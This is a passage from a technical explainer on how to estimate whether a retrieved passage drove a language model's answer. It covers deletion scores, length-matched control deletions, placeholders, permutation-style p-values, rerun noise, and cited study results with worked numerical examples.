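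2. The prompt without the answer passage, for the same 64 questions.
3. The prompt without a control passage, for 59 of them. The control was the passage closest in length to the answer passage among those that didn't contain the reference answer.

They ran every prompt three times and measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference after minor clean-up.

| Comparison | Questions | Difference in exact match | 95% interval |
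|---|---|---|---|
| Intact minus answer passage deleted | 64 | 77.6 | 68.8 to 85.4 |
| Control deleted minus answer passage deleted | 59 | 81.4 | 71.8 to 89.8 |
| Intact minus control deleted | 59 | −4.0 | −9.0 to 1.1 |

Deleting the answer passage lowered the score by 77.6 points, while deleting the control passage had no measurable effect. Each deletion removed a fifth of the prompt's text, a much larger share than it would in a 20-passage prompt. The disruption from removing a passage therefore doesn't explain the large drop.

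The control version scored 4.0 points higher than the intact one, although the interval includes zero. Failed calls may account for the difference. The software gave a score of zero to any call that returned an error or an unreadable answer, which happened in 13 of 192 intact calls (6.8%) and 3 of 177 control calls (1.7%). When Vohra and colleagues excluded these failures, the order of the two versions changed on a second measure that gives partial credit for matching words. Both large gaps remained at 73.4 points or more even under the least favourable reassignment of the failures.

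The 77.6-point figure comes from 64 questions that Vohra and colleagues chose because the model had earlier answered them correctly with the passage and incorrectly without it, so it doesn't apply to ordinary questions. In broader comparisons of 200 to 903 pairs of prompts, exact match was 28.6 to 31.0 points higher when the passage was present, though those prompts also differed in other ways.

Choosing such questions also makes disruption harder to see, because the intact prompts already scored near the maximum. A control deletion that lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.2 would reduce a probability of 0.95 to 0.94, but a probability of 0.60 to 0.55.

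Exact match is also a coarse measure. If the probability of the right answer to one question falls from 0.95 to 0.80, its log-probability falls by 0.17, but the majority of three answers will still be right about 90% of the time. The control matched the answer passage only in length, so the two deletions could have moved the remaining passages differently.

### Controls on ordinary questions

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested control deletions on questions they hadn't picked for a large contrast. The questions require several facts, often from different documents. The researchers deleted the evidence for one step at a time and, separately, background text of similar length. Average accuracy across DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max was:

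| Benchmark | Full prompt | Control deleted | Evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |

On the first three benchmarks, the control deletions changed average accuracy by half a point at most. On FalseCoTQA, which adds false chains of reasoning to the prompt, they lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and by 7.2 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Subtracting the control reduces the average drop there from 27.5 to 23.6 points. The control deletions may have had a larger effect on this benchmark because the false chains leave the models less certain, so a small disturbance changes more answers. The deleted background may also have helped the models reject the false chains.

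Individual answers can change even when average accuracy stays stable. The control deletion made 2.2% to 3.4% of the MuSiQue answers that had been correct with the full prompt wrong, depending on the model. Since average accuracy hardly moved, a similar number of wrong answers must have become right. On a harder version of MuSiQue with competing false paths, 7.0% to 10.3% of the correct answers became wrong.

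Some of these changes would have happened on a rerun without any deletion, but they still matter to a tester who deletes each passage once and checks whether the answer is still right. With 19 irrelevant passages, a 3% rate would produce an average of 0.6 false alarms per prompt, and a 10% rate would produce about two.

*Evidence Interfaces* reports a similar contrast for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 2024 model. Deleting supporting text lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, by 0.241 to 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting distractors of matched length changed F1 by at most 0.063 and often raised it.

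Control edits can do more harm than this, especially in smaller and older models. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, had one model rewrite retrieved passages and another answer from the rewritten text. They replaced the correct answer in that text with "[MASK]" or, as a placebo, did the same to a random stretch of other words of equal length. F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows across three ways of rewriting the passages:

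| Model that answered | Answer masked | Random words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −37 to −45 | −6 to −13 |
| GLM-4.7 | −49 to −65 | −1 to +1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −37 to −47 | +2 to +4 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, masking random words produced up to a third of the apparent effect of masking the answer. Some of that loss may come from missing content, because a random stretch can include a linking fact. The number of edits may also have differed, since Li and colleagues masked every occurrence of the answer but only one random stretch. For the two newer models, subtracting the effect of random masking hardly changes the conclusion.

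### How many sentences matter?

The control deletions above measure accuracy. Older results from Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a rough limit for disruption in log-probabilities. They had Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 1,000 questions, each supplied with a Wikipedia article. Then they deleted each source sentence in turn and recomputed the probability of each response sentence. They counted a source sentence as relevant if deleting it changed that probability by at least a factor of two, or 0.69 in log-probability.

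Even long texts usually had few relevant sentences. The news articles averaged 32 sentences in the main dataset statistics, and the Wikipedia articles averaged 103.

Each of those deletions also shortened the prompt and moved other sentences, and some must have broken references. If this disruption had often reached 0.69, many more sentences would have counted as relevant. So for that model, the disruption from deleting one sentence was usually below 0.69, unless the effect of losing the sentence's content repeatedly cancelled it.

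This is an upper limit, not an estimate of typical disruption. A disruption of 0.2 or 0.5 would not show up in the count, but it could easily reorder the lower half of a ranking. Deleting a whole passage may disrupt more than deleting one sentence, and the effects can add up over a response of several sentences. Tao and colleagues' results for 2026 models also show little average disruption on most benchmarks, but we can't derive a limit in log-probabilities from them.

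### Many controls instead of one

A single control can be unrepresentative. The placebo study has two sets of results for Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset and the same kind of rewritten text. Masking random words lowered the score by about 12.6 points on 808 questions in one set and 1.9 points on 829 questions in the other. A few extra questions could hardly explain the gap, so the result may depend heavily on which words were randomly selected.

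Deleting many irrelevant passages, one at a time, gives a reference distribution: the range of scores that deletion produces when the content doesn't matter. Suppose nine irrelevant passages of 150 tokens have these invented scores:

−0.15, −0.05, 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40

The control deletions have a mean score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.17. A passage that scores 0.30 is within the range of the controls, so its score is weak evidence that its content mattered, while a score of 2.50 is far above every control.

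A formula from work on models' internals turns this comparison into a p-value. *Refit the Probe* (2026) removes one direction from a model's internal vectors and compares the damage with that from removing random directions. If N is the number of controls and n is how many of them score at least as high as the item under test, then

$$p = \frac{n + 1}{N + 1}$$

The passage with a score of 0.30 gets p = (1 + 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.20. The passage with a score of 2.50 gets 0.10, the smallest value possible with nine controls. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. *Refit the Probe* used 500 random directions, which allow a p-value as low as about 0.002. Because a typical prompt has so few passages, reporting the distance from the controls along with the p-value is more informative than reporting the p-value alone. Here, the score of 2.50 is more than 14 standard deviations above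 the controls' mean.

The p-value is valid only if a tested passage whose content didn't matter would behave like the controls, so a 600-token passage needs controls of about 600 tokens. The tester also has to choose the passage before seeing the scores. If all 20 passages are irrelevant and the tester picks the one with the highest score, that passage will get p = 1/20 = 0.05 every time, barring ties.

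If the tester is already deleting each passage in turn, the scores for irrelevant passages provide the reference distribution without extra runs. The difficulty is knowing which passages are irrelevant. Dataset labels can help, or a person can read the passages. Otherwise, the tester can assume that most passages don't matter and use the median of all the scores as the typical disruption. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' counts support that assumption for sentences in long texts, but it is much less safe for five carefully retrieved passages.

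### Small scores can be close to a coin toss

Lei and Liu also used their length-matched deletions to test how well log-probability separates evidence from controls. They measured the average fall in log-probability per token of the original answer in four open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test used 4,459 pairs, each with a supporting sentence and a control from the same paragraph.

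Among pairs where neither deletion changed the answer, deleting the supporting sentence caused the larger drop in only 53.9% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51.0% for the smallest model to 57.0% for the largest. Across all pairs, including those where the answer changed, it was about 63%.

Looking only at unchanged answers excludes many of the largest drops, which makes this a hard test for deletion scores. But a tester ranking low-scoring passages faces a similar situation. In that range, the effect of a passage's content is often no larger than the difference in disruption between deleting one sentence and deleting another. Abbas and colleagues note that redundant passages and memorised facts can also keep scores low.

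Deleting the supporting sentences changed the model's output in ways that the answer's probability mostly didn't capture. Lei and Liu's own method compares the model's scores for every possible first token of the answer before and after the deletion. It ranked the supporting sentence higher in 82.7% of the same pairs. When deletion scores are too close to separate, comparing the whole distribution may therefore help more than calculating the scores to more decimal places.

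### Handling rerun noise

Rerun noise is mainly a problem when the model writes new answers. In the study by Vohra and colleagues, the model gave three valid, identical answers to only 51 of 64 questions with the intact prompt, partly because some calls failed.

If a prompt gives a correct answer with probability a, and the tester runs both it and the edited prompt r times, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

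$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{r}}$$

With a = 0.8 and r = 3, the standard error is 0.33, so a difference of 33 percentage points on one question could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 128 runs of each prompt. Averaging over 59 such questions, with three runs each, reduces it to about 4 points.

A tester can measure this noise by running the intact prompt in two separate batches, since any difference between them comes from rerunning alone. Li and colleagues similarly reran prompts that their edit had left unchanged. The median change in a question's score was zero, but the scores of up to half the questions could have changed without affecting that median.

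It also helps to run all versions of the prompt over the same period, as Vohra and colleagues did, so that changes in the service don't affect only one version. The tester should handle failed calls the same way in every version and report how many each version had. If the tester selects questions based on earlier results, they should also rerun the intact prompt.

### Putting the controls together

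The following example applies the methods together to passage 10. Passage 11 is the control and has the same length. The placeholder is an unrelated passage of 150 tokens. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Log-probability of the original answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| Passage 10 deleted | −2.9 | 0.055 |
| Passage 11 deleted | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| Placeholder instead of passage 10 | −2.5 | 0.082 |

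These four values give three estimates of how much passage 10 mattered and two estimates of the disruption:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | −0.4 − (−2.9) | 2.5 |
| Score adjusted by the control | −0.6 − (−2.9) | 2.3 |
| Placeholder score | −0.4 − (−2.5) | 2.1 |
| Disruption according to the control | −0.4 − (−0.6) | 0.2 |
| Disruption according to the placeholder | −2.5 − (−2.9) | 0.4 |

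On all three estimates, passage 10 mattered a great deal. Without it, the answer becomes between 8 and 12 times less likely. The two estimates of disruption differ by 0.2, for which there are several possible reasons:

- **Passage 10 is present in one comparison and absent in the other.** The control deletion measures disruption while the model can still read the answer in passage 10. The placeholder measures the effect of closing the gap after passage 10 has gone. By then, the answer may depend on another passage, such as passage 14, so moving that passage may matter more.
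- **The placeholder has an effect of its own.** It may contain a word that makes the answer more likely, which would make passage 10 seem less important.
- **The control has a content effect.** If passage 11 is slightly misleading, deleting it helps the model and hides some of the disruption.

To help decide between them, the tester can delete passage 11 from the prompt that already lacks passage 10. If the log-probability falls from −2.9 to −3.3, removing 150 tokens causes a drop of 0.4 once passage 10 is gone, which favours the first explanation. If it falls only to −3.1, the drop is 0.2 with or without passage 10, and the placeholder becomes the more likely cause. This test assumes that the content of passage 11 doesn't start to matter when passage 10 is missing.

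Averaging the three estimates isn't justified, because they measure slightly different things and share some errors. For example, if passage 11 refers back to passage 10, both the deletion and the unrelated placeholder break that reference, and subtracting the control doesn't correct the error. Reporting a range of 2.1 to 2.5, with the method behind each figure, is more accurate.

### What each method holds fixed

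| Method | Positions of the other passages | Length | Sense of the remaining text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | Changed | Changed | May break | Mixes all the effects |
| Length-matched placeholder | Fixed | Fixed | May break, unless the placeholder keeps the references | The filler has its own effects |
| Attention masking | Fixed | Position numbers fixed, but fewer readable tokens | May break | Leaves a gap in the position numbers and needs access to the model |
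| Reordering without deletion | Changed on purpose | Fixed | Kept only if the passages make sense in any order | Doesn't measure the loss of a passage |
| Control deletion | The same in both shortened prompts if the control is a neighbour of equal length | The same in both shortened prompts | May break differently in each | Assumes equal disruption and an irrelevant control |

Combining methods is most useful when their weaknesses differ. A placeholder and a control deletion pair well because only the placeholder adds new text. Reordering the passages adds information when a model favours certain positions, and averaging over rotations can correct a ranking for that preference.

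### When the controls are worth running

A passage with a deletion score of 2.5 needs only a quick check if the controls score between −0.15 and 0.40, because no plausible correction would make the passage look irrelevant. A passage that scores 0.30 needs the full set of controls before anyone cites it as a source of the answer or removes it as useless.

Control deletions are needed to rank passages with close scores, even when both scores are high. If the disruptions from two deletions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.17, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.17 × √2, or about 0.24. Passages scoring 2.5 and 2.2 could therefore be in the wrong order. A gap of about 0.5, or two standard deviations, is a reasonable minimum for treating the order as settled.

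The spread of drops from control deletions has to be measured on the same model and a similar kind of prompt. To rank two passages, a tester can also compare them directly by putting each in the same position in an otherwise identical prompt.
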